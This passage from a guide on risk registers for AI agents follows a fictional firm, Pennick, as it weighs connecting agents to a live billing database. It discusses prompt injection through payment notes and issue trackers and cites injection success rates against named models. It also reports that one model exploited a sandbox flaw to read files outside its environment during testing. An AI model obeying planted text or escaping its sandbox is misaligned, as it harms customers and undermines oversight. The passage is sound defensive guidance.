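In January, Pennick's payments team asks to connect its agents to the live billing database so that they can investigate failed payments. The agents would use the developers' own database accounts. The team drafts this entry:

| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The agent mistakes the live database for the test copy, or follows text in a customer's payment note |
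| Event | It changes or deletes invoices |
| Consequence | Pennick charges customers the wrong amounts and may be unable to reconstruct what they owe |
| Controls | Auto mode's reviewing model, and a line in the project's instruction file that forbids changes |
| Residual rating | 5–25%, catastrophic: high |
| Decision | Refused by D. Hollis |

Hollis should refuse to accept the risk, even though the board's policy allows it for three months. Both controls depend on a model making the right choice, and a backup can't undo charges customers have already paid. The developers' accounts were also set up for people who may need to correct an invoice, which the agent's task does not require. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

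Clinton says the aim of such a review is to find the conditions under which the organisation would approve the agent. Here, the team could connect the agent to a nightly copy of the database in which invented names and amounts replace the real ones. The connector would have its own account that can only read the copy. AWS recommends giving each connector a dedicated account of this kind instead of using the developer's own.

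The credential should also stay off the laptop. According to Clinton, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credentials to connector calls in Cowork's remote sessions, so a hijacked agent has none to steal. Pennick could run its connector on a separate server for the same reason. The worst likely event would then be the agent revealing how the database is organised. Pennick could rate the likelihood of that as 1–5%, the impact as limited and the overall risk as low, and Teale could accept it.

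### Events that reopen the record

A security engineer watches for five events, any of which reopens the entries listed beside it before the expiry date.

| Event | Reason to reopen | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may follow planted text more often, or find routes that the old model missed | All six |
| A new connector | More people may be able to write text the agent reads, or the agent may gain new actions | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
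| A wider allowlist | Strangers may be able to post text or receive uploads at the new host | 1 and 2 |
| Changed vendor terms | The provider may keep code for longer or share it with another company | 3 |
| An incident | It may show that a control failed or that a guess was wrong | The entry concerned, and any that rely on the same control |

A change of model calls for a review even when the new model seems safer. The Decoder reported that in Gray Swan's injection test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. But improvement on one test doesn't guarantee improvement on others. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but its coding and computer-use safety scores fell between those of two earlier models. A later version, Mythos 5.1, exploited a sandbox flaw during external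 testing to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a similar result for Pennick's next model would be a reason to reconsider the fifth entry.

Adding a new tool can change the risk as much as adopting a new model. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If Pennick adds a connector that controls a browser, it can no longer rely on the 0.4% in its estimate.

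Pennick plans its own changes to the model, connectors and hosts, so the owner decides before they take effect. Incidents and changes to vendor terms can happen without warning, and the owner then has five working days to renew or withdraw the acceptance.

Pennick counts near misses as incidents because they provide data that its loss history can't. Suppose a scan of the issue tracker finds that agents read five planted instructions in one month. At that rate, they would read 60 a year instead of the estimated two, and the middle value of the yearly loss would rise from $2,000 to $60,000. Farrant would then have good reason to buy the $15,000 proxy and to disconnect the agents from the issue tracker until the proxy was working.
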